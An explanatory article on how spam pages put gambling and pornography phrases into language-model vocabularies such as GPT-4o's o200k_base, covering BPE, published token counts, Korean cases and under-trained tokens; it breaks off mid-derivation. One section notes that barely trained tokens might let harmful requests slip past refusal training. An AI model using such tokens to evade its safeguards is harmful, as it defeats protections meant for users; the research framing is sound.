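# Spam-derived tokens in language model vocabularies and model safety outside English

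## How a spam phrase becomes a token

A spam-derived token is an entry in a language model's vocabulary that comes from advertising text, usually for online gambling or pornography. Such tokens drew wide attention in May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o. Days later, Zeyi Yang reported in MIT Technology Review that Chinese spam websites had polluted the data used to build the model's new vocabulary. Language Log's *OpenAI's Chinese problem* quotes the article. Researchers have found separately that many models answer harmful requests more readily in some languages than in English. Deciding whether spam-derived tokens explain this difference requires evidence about particular models and languages, and interpreting that evidence requires some knowledge of how a vocabulary is built.

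### Tokens, embeddings and training

A language model works on numbers, so a program called a tokenizer first cuts text into tokens, each with its own number. A token can be a word, part of a word, a single character or a whole phrase. In an example from OpenAI's guide *How to count tokens with Tiktoken*, the sentence "tiktoken is great!" becomes the six numbers 83, 8251, 2488, 382, 2212 and 0. A tokenizer's vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens it can produce. The vocabulary introduced with GPT-4o, o200k_base, has about 200,000 entries, and OpenAI kept using it for later models. Docs.rs' *tiktoken 3.7.1*, the documentation of a third-party library, lists it for models up to GPT-5.6.

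Inside the model, each token has an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it at the input. The smallest version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, uses 768 numbers per token. The model uses a matching list at the output, the unembedding, to score the token as a candidate for the next place in the text. Both lists start with arbitrary values and become useful during pretraining, when the model goes through an enormous amount of raw text and predicts each token from the ones before it, while an algorithm adjusts the model's numbers to improve the predictions. Seeing a token many times makes its embedding reflect how people use it, so a token that never appears in the text is left with an embedding that reflects nothing in particular.

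Pretraining produces a model that will continue any kind of text, including advertisements and instructions for making bombs. Developers then run a second, much smaller stage, post-training, on examples of good answers and judgements of the model's own answers. In this stage the model learns to follow instructions and to refuse requests that would help someone do harm. Developers normally finalize the vocabulary before pretraining, so a mistake in it remains through both stages.

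### Counting pairs

Most vocabularies come from byte-pair encoding (BPE), which Philip Gage published in 1994 as a way to compress data. *SuperBPE* (Liu, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure as greedy and completely deterministic. BPE starts with small units, counts every pair of neighbouring units in a sample of text, and joins the most frequent pair, regardless of meaning, into a new token wherever that pair occurs. It repeats the counting and joining until the vocabulary reaches the size the developer chose.

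In a toy corpus whose starting units are single characters, the word 彩票 ("lottery") occurs in 40 varied sentences, some from the news and some from conversation. Spammers have also pasted the advertisement 天天中彩票 ("win the lottery every day") once on each of 900 hijacked pages, where it stands alone on its line. Apart from 彩票, the 40 sentences share no pair of adjacent characters with the advertisement, and no pair outside the advertisement occurs anywhere near 900 times.

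The advertisement contains four pairs of neighbouring characters, and each pair occurs 900 times on the hijacked pages. The pair 彩+票 occurs another 40 times in the ordinary sentences, so the algorithm merges it first.

| Merge | Leading counts before the merge | New token | The advertisement afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 彩+票 940; 天+天 900; 天+中 900; 中+彩 900 | 彩票 | 天 / 天 / 中 / 彩票 |
| 2 | 天+天 900; 天+中 900; 中+彩票 900 | 天天 | 天天 / 中 / 彩票 |
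| 3 | 天天+中 900; 中+彩票 900 | 天天中 | 天天中 / 彩票 |
| 4 | 天天中+彩票 900 | 天天中彩票 | 天天中彩票 |

Several pairs tie at 900 from the second merge on, and the table uses the leftmost. Breaking ties differently would leave other fragments in the vocabulary, such as 中彩票, but the phrase would still become one token after four merges.

After the fourth merge, the whole phrase occurs 900 times as a single token, and 彩票 occurs 40 times, in the ordinary sentences. The tokens 天天 and 天天中 no longer occur, but BPE keeps them in the vocabulary even though later merges have replaced every instance. In real Chinese, 天天 ("every day") would still be useful because it appears in many other contexts, while 天天中 is just a leftover from building the spam phrase. The vocabulary has a fixed size, and a legitimate word with 850 occurrences is added only after all four merges, because BPE counts copies without distinguishing 900 people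 writing a phrase from one spammer pasting it 900 times.

The phrase is real. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) list 天天中彩票 among the gambling tokens in GPT-4o's vocabulary in *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*. They also found a series of fragments like the one in the table. The five-character Chinese name of a Japanese pornographic actress is a token in o200k_base, and so are two-, three- and four-character pieces of it.

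Zhang and colleagues then tried to reproduce the effect. They took web pages related to the actress from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, mixed them into the Pile, an open collection of training text, and ran BPE on the result. When such pages made up about 0.5 percent of the mix, the name became token number 181,497, close to its number in o200k_base, 185,946. BPE assigns token numbers roughly in order of frequency, and shares well above or below 0.5 percent gave the name and its fragments clearly different numbers. OpenAI has not published the text behind its vocabulary, so 0.5 percent is only an estimate of the share in that text. Even so, the experiment shows that spam pages in a corpus are enough to produce such tokens.

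Spammers also insert their messages into unrelated websites, in Chinese and in other languages, to make the messages more prominent. Zhang and colleagues looked at one Chinese news page in mC4, a public multilingual collection of web text. Most of the page was ordinary, but its beginning and end were full of spam, and one gambling phrase, 大发快三, appeared 67 times. BPE counts every one of those occurrences, even though they all come from the same page.

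Unlike the toy example, real systems start from bytes, the units of computer storage, rather than characters. A Chinese character takes three bytes in the standard encoding, UTF-8, so the advertisement begins as fifteen bytes. If BPE assembles the characters first, it needs two merges for each of the four different characters, plus the four merges in the table, for a total of twelve. But BPE can also merge bytes across character boundaries. In the toy corpus, the last byte of 彩 appears next to the first byte of 票 exactly as often as the bytes within either character appear next to each other. Schmidt, Tanner and Pinter (2026), in *Faster Superword Tokenization*, cite a count of 874 tokens in GPT-4o's vocabulary that cross a character boundary. In a large corpus, though, common characters appear in so many settings that their own bytes usually join first.

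### Why spaces matter

Before BPE counts anything, the tokenizer splits the text into chunks, traditionally at the spaces, and no merge can cross a split. An English advertisement therefore would not become a single token, even if it were pasted on 900 pages. "Win the lottery every day" is split into five chunks, one per word, with each space attached to the word after it. Each word may become a token, and most are already in any English vocabulary. *Entropy-Driven Pre-Tokenization for Byte-Pair Encoding* (2025) describes these splits as hard constraints on merging and points out that written Chinese has no spaces to mark them.

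The splitting rule of o200k_base is public. Glama hosts a copy of the OpenAI source file that contains it, and Schmidt and colleagues explain it piece by piece. The rule is a pattern of seven alternatives that the tokenizer tries in order at each point in the text. The first alternative, which handles most words, matches one optional leading character that is not a letter, a digit or a line break, and then a run of letters. The run ends at a space, a digit, a punctuation mark or a capital letter that follows a lowercase one, so "camelCase" becomes two chunks. Chinese characters count as letters without case, and the pattern never splits between two of them, so 天天中彩票 is one chunk, and so is a whole clause up to the next comma.

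Japanese characters behave the same way. Thai does too, because the pattern accepts the vowel signs and tone marks written above and below Thai consonants. Schmidt and colleagues add Burmese, Khmer and Lao to the scripts that do not separate words with spaces. The pattern also allows one optional character, such as an underscore, before the letters. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, the longest Chinese token in o200k_base is an advertisement for free pornographic video that begins with an underscore.

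Spaces, rather than anything else about English, keep common phrases from becoming single tokens. When Liu and colleagues built a tokenizer that drops the rule about spaces partway through training, common English word sequences became tokens. Their example sentence, "By the way, I am a fan of the Milky Way", went from thirteen tokens to seven. In any language, a string without spaces can become a single token. Google's Gemma models have the token हिंदीखरीदारी, the Hindi words for "Hindi" and "shopping" run together. But a spam phrase in Hindi, Arabic or Swahili with normal spacing is no more likely to become one token than an English one, which limits how many languages this mechanism can affect.

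The rule also affects what we can infer about training data from a vocabulary. Tianle Cai of Princeton University, who published a list of GPT-4o's longest Chinese tokens, blamed careless data cleaning. "The English tokens seem fine, but the Chinese ones are not," Fanatical Futurist (2024) quotes him as saying. He may well be right about the cleaning, but English text with just as much spam would have left far fewer visible traces, because the rule would have kept the telltale phrases from becoming tokens.

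A lack of spaces makes spam tokens possible but isn't enough to produce them. OpenAI's previous vocabulary, cl100k_base, used a similar splitting rule. Zai and Klampanos (2026) note in *Peek2* that its chunks are usually words in Latin scripts and "subsentences" in East Asian ones. Yet Zhang and colleagues found no polluted Chinese tokens in cl100k_base, but hundreds in its successor, o200k_base. The newer vocabulary is twice as large, so merges continue further down the list of frequent pairs, and it was probably built from different text. Long tokens are not bad in themselves. Liu and colleagues observe that Chinese and Japanese tokens can cover entire sentences and that models still seem to do well in both languages.

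### One text for the vocabulary, another for the model

A spam token takes up space in the vocabulary, but it becomes a problem when developers build the vocabulary from one body of text and train the model on another. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, trace under-trained tokens, those that rarely or never appeared in the model's training text, to this mismatch. Developers usually build the tokenizer separately, from a smaller sample that should resemble the training text but often does not. They may clean the training text more thoroughly, take it from other sources, or reuse a vocabulary that someone else made years before.

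If the developers of the toy model filter out the 900 hijacked pages before pretraining and keep the 40 ordinary sentences, the token 彩票 still occurs 40 times, but 天天中彩票 and both fragments never occur. These three tokens stay in the vocabulary, and the tokenizer will produce the whole-phrase token whenever a user types the advertisement, but the model has had no chance to learn what it means. This gap comes from cleaning the data, which is otherwise good practice. If the developers had left the spam in, the model would have trained on the phrase 900 times, though the fragment 天天中 would still never have appeared as a token.

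Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins noticed the problem early in 2023 while studying how the embeddings of OpenAI's older GPT models cluster. The same odd strings kept appearing near the centre of all the embeddings. One was the username " SolidGoldMagikarp", with a leading space. *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (2023) reports that ChatGPT, when asked about the string, responded as if it were the word "distribute". Rumbelow and Watkins then asked a version of GPT-3 to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary and retried the failures on ChatGPT, which left 374 problem tokens. About 241 of these were pieces of familiar words, such as "bsite", which ChatGPT completed to "website". The other 133 or so produced stranger output: evasions, insults, and unrelated words spelled out letter by letter. These tokens included the fragment "GoldMagikarp" and several Japanese strings,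 along with fragments of those strings. The term "glitch token" now covers any token that causes such output, whatever the reason.

Rumbelow and Watkins offered their explanation as possible and partial. The vocabulary came from scraped web pages, and many of the strange tokens looked like text from the back ends of online shops, from Reddit threads and from game logs, which the more carefully selected training text may have left out. Land and Bartolo later found stronger evidence for this idea by comparing models that share a vocabulary. For each model, they took the 2 percent of tokens that looked most suspect from its internal numbers and counted those it almost never produced, even when the prompt called for only that token. GPT-NeoX 20B, whose vocabulary was made from the same text it was trained on, the Pile, had 10 such tokens among 993 candidates, while OLMo, an open model with the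 same vocabulary but different training text, had 178 among 993.

The older vocabulary shows a similar pattern. GPT-2 XL had 67 confirmed under-trained tokens among 999 candidates, and GPT-J, an independent model that uses GPT-2's vocabulary, had 200. This comparison is a little less clean because the two models store their embeddings differently and Land and Bartolo had to use different measures to pick the candidates. " SolidGoldMagikarp" was under-trained in GPT-J but not in GPT-2. A polluted vocabulary therefore doesn't show that its tokens are under-trained, because that also depends on the model. A commenter in the forum thread *Found a really interesting pattern in GPT2 tokens* drew the same distinction for the Chinese spam in OpenAI's newer vocabulary, saying that either the tokens never occurred in training or the training text still contains a good deal of pornographic spam.

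### Three possible harms

The most direct harm is a nonsensical answer. When a user types a phrase that the tokenizer turns into an under-trained token, the model cannot repeat the phrase or explain it, or it confidently explains something different. How much this matters depends on how often the token comes up. An ordinary Chinese question about the lottery contains 彩票, which the model handles well, and not the advertising phrase 天天中彩票. Models that fetch web pages on their own are more likely to encounter the full phrase, and Land and Bartolo mention this kind of use as a reason for concern.

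A lapse in refusal would be more serious and harder to establish. Developers teach refusal during post-training with requests in more or less normal language. A token the model has barely been trained on might put a harmful request outside the range where that training works, and Land and Bartolo list this among the risks. To show this, an experimenter would have to give the same model the same harmful requests in the same language, with and without the polluted token, and find a higher harmful-answer rate (the share of such requests that the model answers harmfully) with the token present. A high overall rate in Thai or Chinese would not be enough evidence, because the test requests may not contain any polluted tokens.

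A model may also write spam in the middle of an answer about something else. During pretraining, a token that is never the correct next token gets a lower and lower score, so a model hardly ever writes a phrase that was missing from its training text. A model that outputs gambling advertisements was therefore probably trained on many of them. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this happened with OpenAI's models. They suspect that pretraining links the advertisements to one another because they appear side by side on spam pages, and that post-training never touches them, so one polluted token in a prompt tends to bring out others in the reply.

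## What published vocabularies contain

OpenAI publishes its token lists so that customers can work out what a request will cost. On May 14, 2024, the day after the release of GPT-4o, Tianle Cai extracted the hundred longest Chinese tokens from the new list and posted them on GitHub. According to MIT Technology Review's *GPT-4o's Chinese token-training data is polluted by spam and porn websites* (2024), only three were common enough for everyday conversation, and the rest were gambling or pornography terms. A follow-up article quoted by Language Log counts more than 90 of the 100 as spam, including "Beijing race car betting" and "China welfare lottery every day". Two of the exceptions were "socialism with Chinese characteristics" and "People's Republic of China".

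At least five of GPT-4o's Chinese tokens contained the name of the same pornographic site. Google had indexed a page on a US National Institutes of Health website that listed this site, which fits spammers' habit of planting advertisements on unrelated pages. By contrast, the longest Chinese tokens in the older vocabulary, cl100k_base, were ordinary terms like "life cycles" and "auto-generation", Zhengyang Geng, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, told MIT Technology Review.

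The longest tokens are a skewed sample, though. Many Chinese words have only two characters, so a token of eight or ten characters is nearly always a phrase copied word for word many times. A similar list from the year before shows the same effect without the spam. suchenzang (2023) found about 1,500 tokens with three or more characters in the 64,000-token vocabulary of Baichuan, a Chinese model. They included "nucleic acid amplification testing", "wear mask", "General Secretary Xi Jinping" and "The copyright belongs to the original author". These are also stock phrases, but from pandemic notices, Party news and website footers.

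A commenter at Language Log made the same point about GPT-4o, arguing that spammers repeat themselves a lot and in longer phrases, so the list overstates how much of the text was spam. The blog post had mistaken the 90 percent figure for the share of spam in the model's training text, which Cai's list can't be used to estimate. Finding out how common these tokens are required going through the shorter ones too.

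### Counting the polluted tokens

Zhang and colleagues did this for o200k_base and then for eight other vocabularies. First, a panel of six experts with doctorates in fields including philosophy, sociology, Chinese linguistics and computer science defined a polluted Chinese token as one with "undesirable, uncommon, or useless content" by the standards of mainstream Chinese linguistics. Undesirable content is illegal or unethical, uncommon content would hardly appear in standard Chinese, and useless content has no real linguistic value. This definition covers more than spam. For example, the panel classed 给主人留下些什么吧 ("leave something for the master") as useless, and it seems to be a website's prompt to leave its owner a comment.

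The panel sorted polluted tokens into five categories. The counts below are for tokens of three or more Chinese characters in o200k_base.

| Category | What it covers | Example | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online gambling | Betting sites and lotteries | 菲律宾申博 ("Philippine Sunbet", a betting site) | 459 |
| Adult content | Open or veiled sexual references | 青青草 ("green grass", the name of pornographic software) | 219 |
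| Online video | Streaming sites and their stock phrases | 免费视频 ("free video") | 47 |
| Anomalous | Rare or odd phrases, or phrases without a context | 大香蕉 ("big banana") | 34 |
| Online game | Unofficial game services | 传奇私服 ("Legend private server") | 14 |

Six undergraduates joined the experts to label the tokens, making twelve native speakers in all. When a token's meaning was plain, they labelled it directly. Otherwise they searched Google for the exact phrase in a private browser window, and if at least three of the first five results were gambling or pornography, they gave the token that label. "Green grass" was labelled as adult content this way. They put anything still unclear in the anomalous category. Zhang and colleagues told the labellers that there was no absolutely correct label and asked for each person's own understanding. Their description of the procedure includes no figure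 for how often the twelve agreed.

Chinese developers' vocabularies can contain more than 28,000 Chinese tokens, too many to label by hand, so Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier on 3,920 labelled tokens from OpenAI's vocabulary, keeping a fifth for validation. They started from GLM-4-32B, a Chinese model whose own vocabulary is fairly clean, because OpenAI's newer models often cannot explain or even repeat these tokens. For each token, a program adds the titles, snippets, addresses and dates of the top ten Google results to the prompt, and the classifier labels the token with one of the five categories or "normal".

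The table below gives the results from Zhang and colleagues. The numbers of long Chinese tokens, those with three or more characters, are approximate because they were calculated by dividing the published counts by the published percentages.

| Vocabulary | Polluted tokens | Gambling or pornography only | Long Chinese tokens | Polluted share of long tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o200k_base (GPT-4o, o1, o3, GPT-4.5, GPT-4.1, o4-mini) | 773 | 678 | 1,660 | 46.6% |
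| BLOOM | 118 | 8 | 7,000 | 1.68% |
| Qwen2, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 | 48 | 14 | 4,800 | 1.00% |
| GLM-4 | 19 | 6 | 7,600 | 0.25% |
| DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 | 17 | 6 | 10,000 | 0.17% |
| Llama 3, 3.1, 3.2 | 6 | 2 | 100 | 5.77% |
| MiniCPM | 6 | 2 | 100 | 5.77% |
| Gemma 1, Gemma 2 | 1 | 0 | 1,250 | 0.08% |
| cl100k_base (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo) | 0 | 0 | not given | 0% |

Nearly half of the long Chinese tokens in o200k_base are polluted, but they make up only about 0.4 percent of the whole vocabulary. DeepSeek's vocabulary has six times as many long Chinese tokens and hardly any pollution, so including many Chinese phrases does not by itself pollute a vocabulary. In Llama 3, Meta's open model, 5.77 percent of the long Chinese tokens are polluted, but that is only six tokens out of roughly a hundred. MiniCPM has the same figures, and the lists for the two models contain the same recognizable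 phrases, so one vocabulary may have been counted twice.

The developers of Qwen, GLM-4 and Llama 3 built their vocabularies by adding tokens for other languages to cl100k_base. Since cl100k_base has no polluted tokens, any that Zhang and colleagues found in the other three vocabularies were among the added tokens.

### Why the published figures differ

The paper's November 2025 conference version gives the share of GPT-4o's long Chinese tokens classed as pornography or gambling as more than 23 percent, while the October 2026 revision gives it as more than 40 percent. Both versions have the same results table, which shows 678 such tokens out of about 1,660, or 41 percent, so the revised figure is the one to use.

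The lower figure was most likely calculated from a different set of tokens. Zhang and colleagues used 3,920 tokens for their classifier, of which 912 (23.3 percent) were polluted. Those 912 cover all five categories and apparently include two-character tokens such as 毛片 ("pornographic film"). The conference version describes more than 3,500 tokens as having more than two characters, but a screenshot of the labelling tool shows 2,618 tokens with exactly two characters and only 923 longer ones, for a total of 3,541.

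The screenshot's count of 923 long tokens conflicts with the 1,660 implied by the percentages, and the paper does not explain the difference. If 923 were right, 84 percent of long tokens would be polluted. The number of polluted tokens is therefore more reliable than any percentage based on it. With either total, long tokens are polluted far more often than short ones. If the 912 polluted tokens include the 773 long ones, the other 139 have two characters and make up only 5 or 6 percent of all tokens of that length.

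### Is "watch online" pollution?

One example of a polluted token is 在线观看 ("watch online"). Pirate and pornographic video sites use the phrase constantly, but so do lawful streaming services, and a Chinese speaker might type it in everyday use. Calling it pollution makes sense only as a guess about which pages made it frequent enough to become a token. The same is true of some tokens labeled as gambling. Qwen's list includes 大发快三 ("Dafa Quick Three"), a phrase familiar from spam pages, but also 老虎机 ("slot machine") and 体育彩票 ("sports lottery"), the name of a legal, state-run lottery in China.

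The labels are even less convincing for the cleaner vocabularies. DeepSeek's six "adult" tokens include 性生活 ("sex life") and phrases translated as "sexual disease" and "sexual problem", all of which could appear in a health column. The only token labeled polluted in Google's Gemma is 的游戏 ("of game"), a grammatical particle followed by the word for "game". GLM-4's list includes 爱奇艺 (iQiYi, a major streaming company), 英雄联盟 ("League of Legends") and a recipe step, 锅内倒入植物油烧热 ("pour vegetable oil into the pan and heat it").

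Mistakes like these are expected because the classifier was trained on a vocabulary in which almost a quarter of the labelled tokens were polluted. If a vocabulary had 10,000 long Chinese tokens and no spam, an error rate of only 0.17 percent would lead the classifier to flag 17 tokens as polluted, the same number it flagged for DeepSeek. The differences among the cleaner vocabularies therefore mean little, and some of those vocabularies may contain no spam.

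People labelled OpenAI's vocabulary, and 678 tokens remain after every video, game and anomalous token is dropped. If half of those labels were wrong, the remaining 339 would still be 24 times the number for Qwen, even if all of Qwen's labels were right. The ranking therefore does not depend on whether tokens like "watch online" count as spam.

A label based on search results indicates what kind of page a phrase tends to appear on, which is what Zhang and colleagues needed to trace the spam in the data. The drawback for studying model behaviour is that the label does not show whether the token is useful or whether a particular model has learned it.

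### From a token's number to its share of the text

Because BPE adds frequent pairs first, a token's number holds some information about how often the phrase occurred. Zhang and colleagues turn this into an estimate with the help of Zipf's law, the observation that a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank. The tenth most common word occurs about a tenth as often as the most common one. If tokens behave similarly, token number *i* occurs about

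F(i) = e^a × i^b

times, where *a* and *b* are constants to be fitted and *b* is near −1. Taking logarithms gives log F = a + b log i, a straight line. To find the constants, one builds a vocabulary from an open body of text, counts how often each token really occurs there, and plots the counts against the token numbers on logarithmic scales.

Many tokens fall well above or below the line, so Zhang and colleagues fit three lines using quantile regression, which can penalize misses above and below a line by different amounts. For the upper line they set the method's parameter to 0.999, which penalizes a point above the line 999 times as much as a point equally far below it. This pushes the line up until about 99.9 percent of the points lie under it. A parameter of 0.01 gives a lower line with about 1 percent of the points beneath it, and 0.5 gives a median. The structure of BPE provides a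 check, since a phrase can't occur more often than any of its pieces, or less often than a longer phrase that contains it.

They tested the method on four open collections of training text (the Pile, C4, Dolma and Roots) after mixing Chinese web pages into each. They then fitted the lines on one collection and checked whether the true frequencies of polluted tokens in another fell between the upper and lower lines. At least 96 percent did, except in Dolma, where only 60 to 69 percent did. This test is lenient because the two outer lines are meant to enclose nearly everything.

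Zhang and colleagues ran a more demanding test on mC4, the public web collection with the spam-ridden news page. They estimated from token numbers that 3.13 percent of its Chinese text was polluted. After checking each token by hand, they found that the true figure was 2.14 percent. The estimate was too high by almost half, and the breakdown by category was even less reliable. So the method can distinguish a corpus with a few percent of spam from one with 20 percent, but not one with 2 percent from one with 3.

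Using their fitted median, Zhang and colleagues estimate that GPT-4o's token 185,946, the Chinese name of a pornographic actress, makes up 0.000085 percent of the text. A simplified version of the calculation assumes that frequencies follow Zipf's law exactly, so that token number *i* occurs C/i times for some constant C. The 200,000 tokens then occur about 12.8 × C times in total, and the name accounts for 1 in 12.8 × 185,946 of those occurrences, or about 0.00004 percent. Its share of the text measured in bytes is larger, because its five characters take up fifteen bytes, more than most tokens.

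The second step uses the name's frequency to estimate how much of the text comes from pages that contain it. Zhang and colleagues collected such pages from Common Crawl and measured the name's share of their text. They do not state this share in their main calculation, but dividing 0.000085 percent by their final answer of 0.5 percent gives about 0.017 percent, or one byte in 5,900. If pages in OpenAI's text repeated the name twice as densely, the final answer would be 0.25 percent. The 0.5 percent covers all the text on those pages, and the name is a tiny part of it.

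The paper also claims that the name appears about 2.6 times as often as 您好 (a polite "hello"). The greeting is token 188,633, close to the name's number, so an estimate based on rank should make the two about equally frequent. The factor seems to come from length. The name is fifteen bytes long and the greeting is six, so the name takes up about 2.6 times as much text at a similar frequency.

### Recovering the language mixture

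Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, use the order of BPE's merges for a different purpose, to find out how much of a tokenizer's text was in each language. At every step, BPE must have picked the most frequent pair available, so each merge rules out some mixtures. Suppose that in a sample of English the pair t+h occurs 10 times per thousand pairs, and a semicolon followed by a line break never occurs. In a sample of program code, the rates are 2 and 12. If a tokenizer merged the semicolon pair first, and *c* is the share of code, then 12c must be at least 10(1 − c) + 2c, which means that at least half of the text was code. (In GPT-4o's vocabulary, the semicolon and line break were merge number 52.)

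Thousands of such inequalities narrow down the possible mixtures. The samples never match the original text exactly, so some inequalities will contradict each other. Hayase and colleagues therefore allow violations and use linear programming, a standard optimization method, to find the mixture with the smallest total violation.

"Data Mixture Inference" (Hayase et al., 2024) estimates each language's share of a tokenizer's training text from the tokenizer's merge rules. On tokenizers built from known mixtures of ten languages, the typical error in a language's share was around 0.015 percentage points, compared with about 5 points for assigning each token in the vocabulary to a language and counting. The method's typical error rose to nearly 2 points when the tokenizers were built from web text but the estimates relied on samples from Wikipedia. That is probably closer to the situation with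 a commercial tokenizer, where nobody outside the company has the original text.

Hayase and colleagues estimate that 39 percent of the text used to build GPT-4o's vocabulary was in languages other than English, compared with 3.2 percent for the previous vocabulary. The most common were French at 2.9 percent, Russian and Spanish at 2.8 each, Portuguese at 2.3, Dutch at 2.0, German at 1.8, Arabic at 1.6 and Hindi at 1.4. Chinese is not on that list, so its estimated share is at most 1.4 percent.

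This makes the 0.5 percent estimate hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues introduce it as a share of GPT-4o's Chinese text, and their formula divides by Chinese tokens only. But they tested it by mixing the pages into the whole of the Pile, which is almost entirely English. Their intermediate figure of 0.000085 percent is also about the right size for a share of the whole text, as the simplified calculation shows. If 0.5 percent is a share of the whole, and Chinese made up at most 1.4 percent, then pages mentioning a single actress would make up more than a third of all the Chinese text. Some of those pages could be foreign-language sites with Chinese spam planted in them, which would lower that fraction a little. If 0.5 percent is a share of the Chinese text, the pages were at most 0.007 percent of the whole, and the experiment with the Pile tested a share some seventy times larger.

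Zhang and colleagues call the estimate a speculation they cannot verify, and it is too uncertain to rely on as a measurement of OpenAI's data.

Both methods also describe only the text used to build the tokenizer, which can differ from the text used to train the model. The two probably differed for Meta's first Llama model. Meta reported that books made up 4.5 percent of the training text, but Hayase and colleagues estimated 23.1 percent from the merges. They suspect that Meta built the tokenizer from different text, mainly books. The share of spam could likewise differ between OpenAI's tokenizer text and its training text. The merges in o200k_base reflect a sample from 2024 or earlier, but the models that share this vocabulary have come out over several years, and the gambling text in each one's pretraining data could range from none to a great deal.

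### Korean and other languages

The best evidence outside Chinese comes from Korean. *KORMo* (2025), a report on an open Korean-English model developed mainly at the university KAIST, lists harmful tokens in several vocabularies. It lists about 40 for HyperCLOVA X, from the Korean company Naver, nearly all of them from advertisements. Examples are 토토사이트 ("Toto site", for sports betting), 바카라 ("baccarat") and 출장마사지 ("outcall massage", a common front for prostitution). It lists four for Llama, all related to massage or call girls. The tokens listed for LG's model EXAONE are mostly swear words, which belong to ordinary language, along with a few gambling terms such as 카지노 ("casino").

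Many of the HyperCLOVA X tokens begin with a stray syllable, such as 동출장마사지, 면출장마사지 and 역출장마사지. The first syllables are endings of Korean place names, meaning "neighbourhood", "township" and "station", and the rest means "outcall massage". These tokens probably come from nearly identical advertisements, one for each locality. The rest of the place name varies too much to become part of the token, but the last syllable recurs, so BPE merges it with the phrase that follows.

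Spaces between words help keep a spam phrase from becoming a single token, but only if the spammers use them. Korean is written with spaces, but the spammers ran the words together.

The developers of KORMo also ran what was in effect a controlled experiment on where such tokens come from. They built one tokenizer from 20 gigabytes of synthetic text (text written by other language models), 85 percent English and 15 percent Korean. They built another from the same amount of text in the same language ratio, but with 30 percent of the text in each language replaced by web pages. The list of harmful Korean tokens grew from 4 to more than 90, although the second tokenizer's data included only about 0.9 gigabytes of Korean web text. That text came from FineWeb-2, a public collection meant for training models. The new tokens included 솔레어카지노 ("Solaire Casino") and its fragment 레어카지노 ("-laire Casino"),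 the same kind of leftover that BPE produces in Chinese.

These labels also contain errors. The list for the second tokenizer includes 출장, which on its own is the everyday word for a business trip. It also includes 에티오피, the first four syllables of "Ethiopia", probably because the last two match a slang term from prostitution advertisements. Removing such errors would still leave dozens of obvious advertisements.

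It is less clear whether Korean spam got into o200k_base. MIT Technology Review mentions one social media user who reported as much pornography and gambling among the Korean tokens as among the Chinese ones. Zhang and colleagues say Korean has a similar problem, but they cite the same article, so this adds no new evidence. A Language Log commenter who looked at the longest Korean tokens disagreed, finding them mostly mundane. Dozens were common verbs with formal endings, and others were English words spelled out in Korean, such as "site", which takes three syllables. The figures in *KORMo* do not settle the question because the GPT vocabulary it examines has hardly any Korean tokens.

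There is even less evidence for other languages. Deedy Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures who speaks Hindi and Bengali, read the lists of longest tokens in both languages and found names like "Narendra" and words for "Prime Minister" and "university", but no spam. Das suspects that websites in these languages are mostly news and attract few spammers. Both languages also put spaces between words, which would have kept most such spam out of the lists even if it were common online.

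Henry Luo, a researcher in Hong Kong, compared the longest GPT-4o tokens across languages and found that the Russian ones were about government and public institutions, while the Japanese ones contained many ways to say "thank you". Luo sorted the tokens with automatic language detectors, which do badly on single words. Commenters at Language Log noticed "understandably" in the German list and "adipiscing", a word from the fake Latin that designers use as placeholder text, in the Italian list. The Russian and Japanese lists are less prone to such errors because their scripts make the languages easier to identify.

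Some Japanese tokens in o200k_base come from unusual sources. One is 風吹けば名無し ("nameless if the wind blows"), a default user name on the message board 2channel. It became frequent because the board's software printed it next to every anonymous post, not because of advertising. The Thai tokens include วิเคราะห์บอลวันนี้ ("today's football analysis") and a few similar phrases. These could come from betting sites or ordinary sports pages, and we can't determine which from the tokens alone. No one has yet studied Thai, Japanese or Russian tokens the way Zhang and colleagues studied Chinese ones.

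### Newer models

The count for o200k_base also applies to models outside the table. Zhang and colleagues note that GPT-5 and gpt-oss, the model whose weights OpenAI released in 2025, use the same vocabulary, and the library documentation mentioned earlier lists it for GPT-5.6 too. Any Chinese spam token in GPT-4o's vocabulary is therefore in theirs, with the same token number. The documentation doesn't cover GPT-6, so the count of 773 polluted tokens can't be assumed to apply to it.

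Google's Gemma vocabulary is a subset of the one for its larger Gemini models. Hayase and colleagues think Google probably made it by cutting off the end of the Gemini list. If so, Gemma's clean result also applies to the first part of Gemini's vocabulary at the time, but not to the rarer tokens that Google removed. In o200k_base, some of the spam is near the end of the list, including the actress's name at number 185,946 of about 200,000. Anthropic released the tokenizer for its first two generations of Claude but not the one for Claude 3, so outsiders can't do this kind of count for Claude 3.

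## Finding under-trained tokens in model weights

Whether a model has learned a polluted token depends on its training text, which most developers keep secret. But some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone who downloads them can look for tokens whose embeddings barely changed during training.

### What happens to a token that never appears

At each training step, the algorithm calculates each weight's gradient, which is how much the model's prediction error would change if that weight rose slightly. It then adjusts the weight a little to reduce the error. A token's input embedding affects the prediction only if the token occurs in the current text. Otherwise the embedding's gradient is zero, and the embedding doesn't change.

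The exception is weight decay, the common practice of shrinking weights slightly at each training step to keep them from growing too large. If every step multiplies an embedding by 0.99997, the embedding of a token that never appears will shrink to about 5 percent of its starting length after 100,000 steps. Even without weight decay, an absent token usually has a short input embedding because the starting values tend to be small.

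At the output, every training step changes the unembeddings of all tokens, including absent ones. To predict the next token, the model condenses the text so far into a list of numbers, h. It scores each token i by multiplying h and the token's unembedding w_i entry by entry and adding up the products, which is written w_i · h. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(w_i · h) / Σ_j exp(w_j · h)

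The sum runs over every token j in the vocabulary. The usual measure of error is L = −log p_y, where y is the token that actually comes next. Its gradient with respect to w_i is

∂L/∂w_i = (p_i − 1[i = y]) h

where 1[i = y] equals 1 if token i is the correct one and 0 if it isn't. The algorithm subtracts a small multiple of this gradient from w_i.

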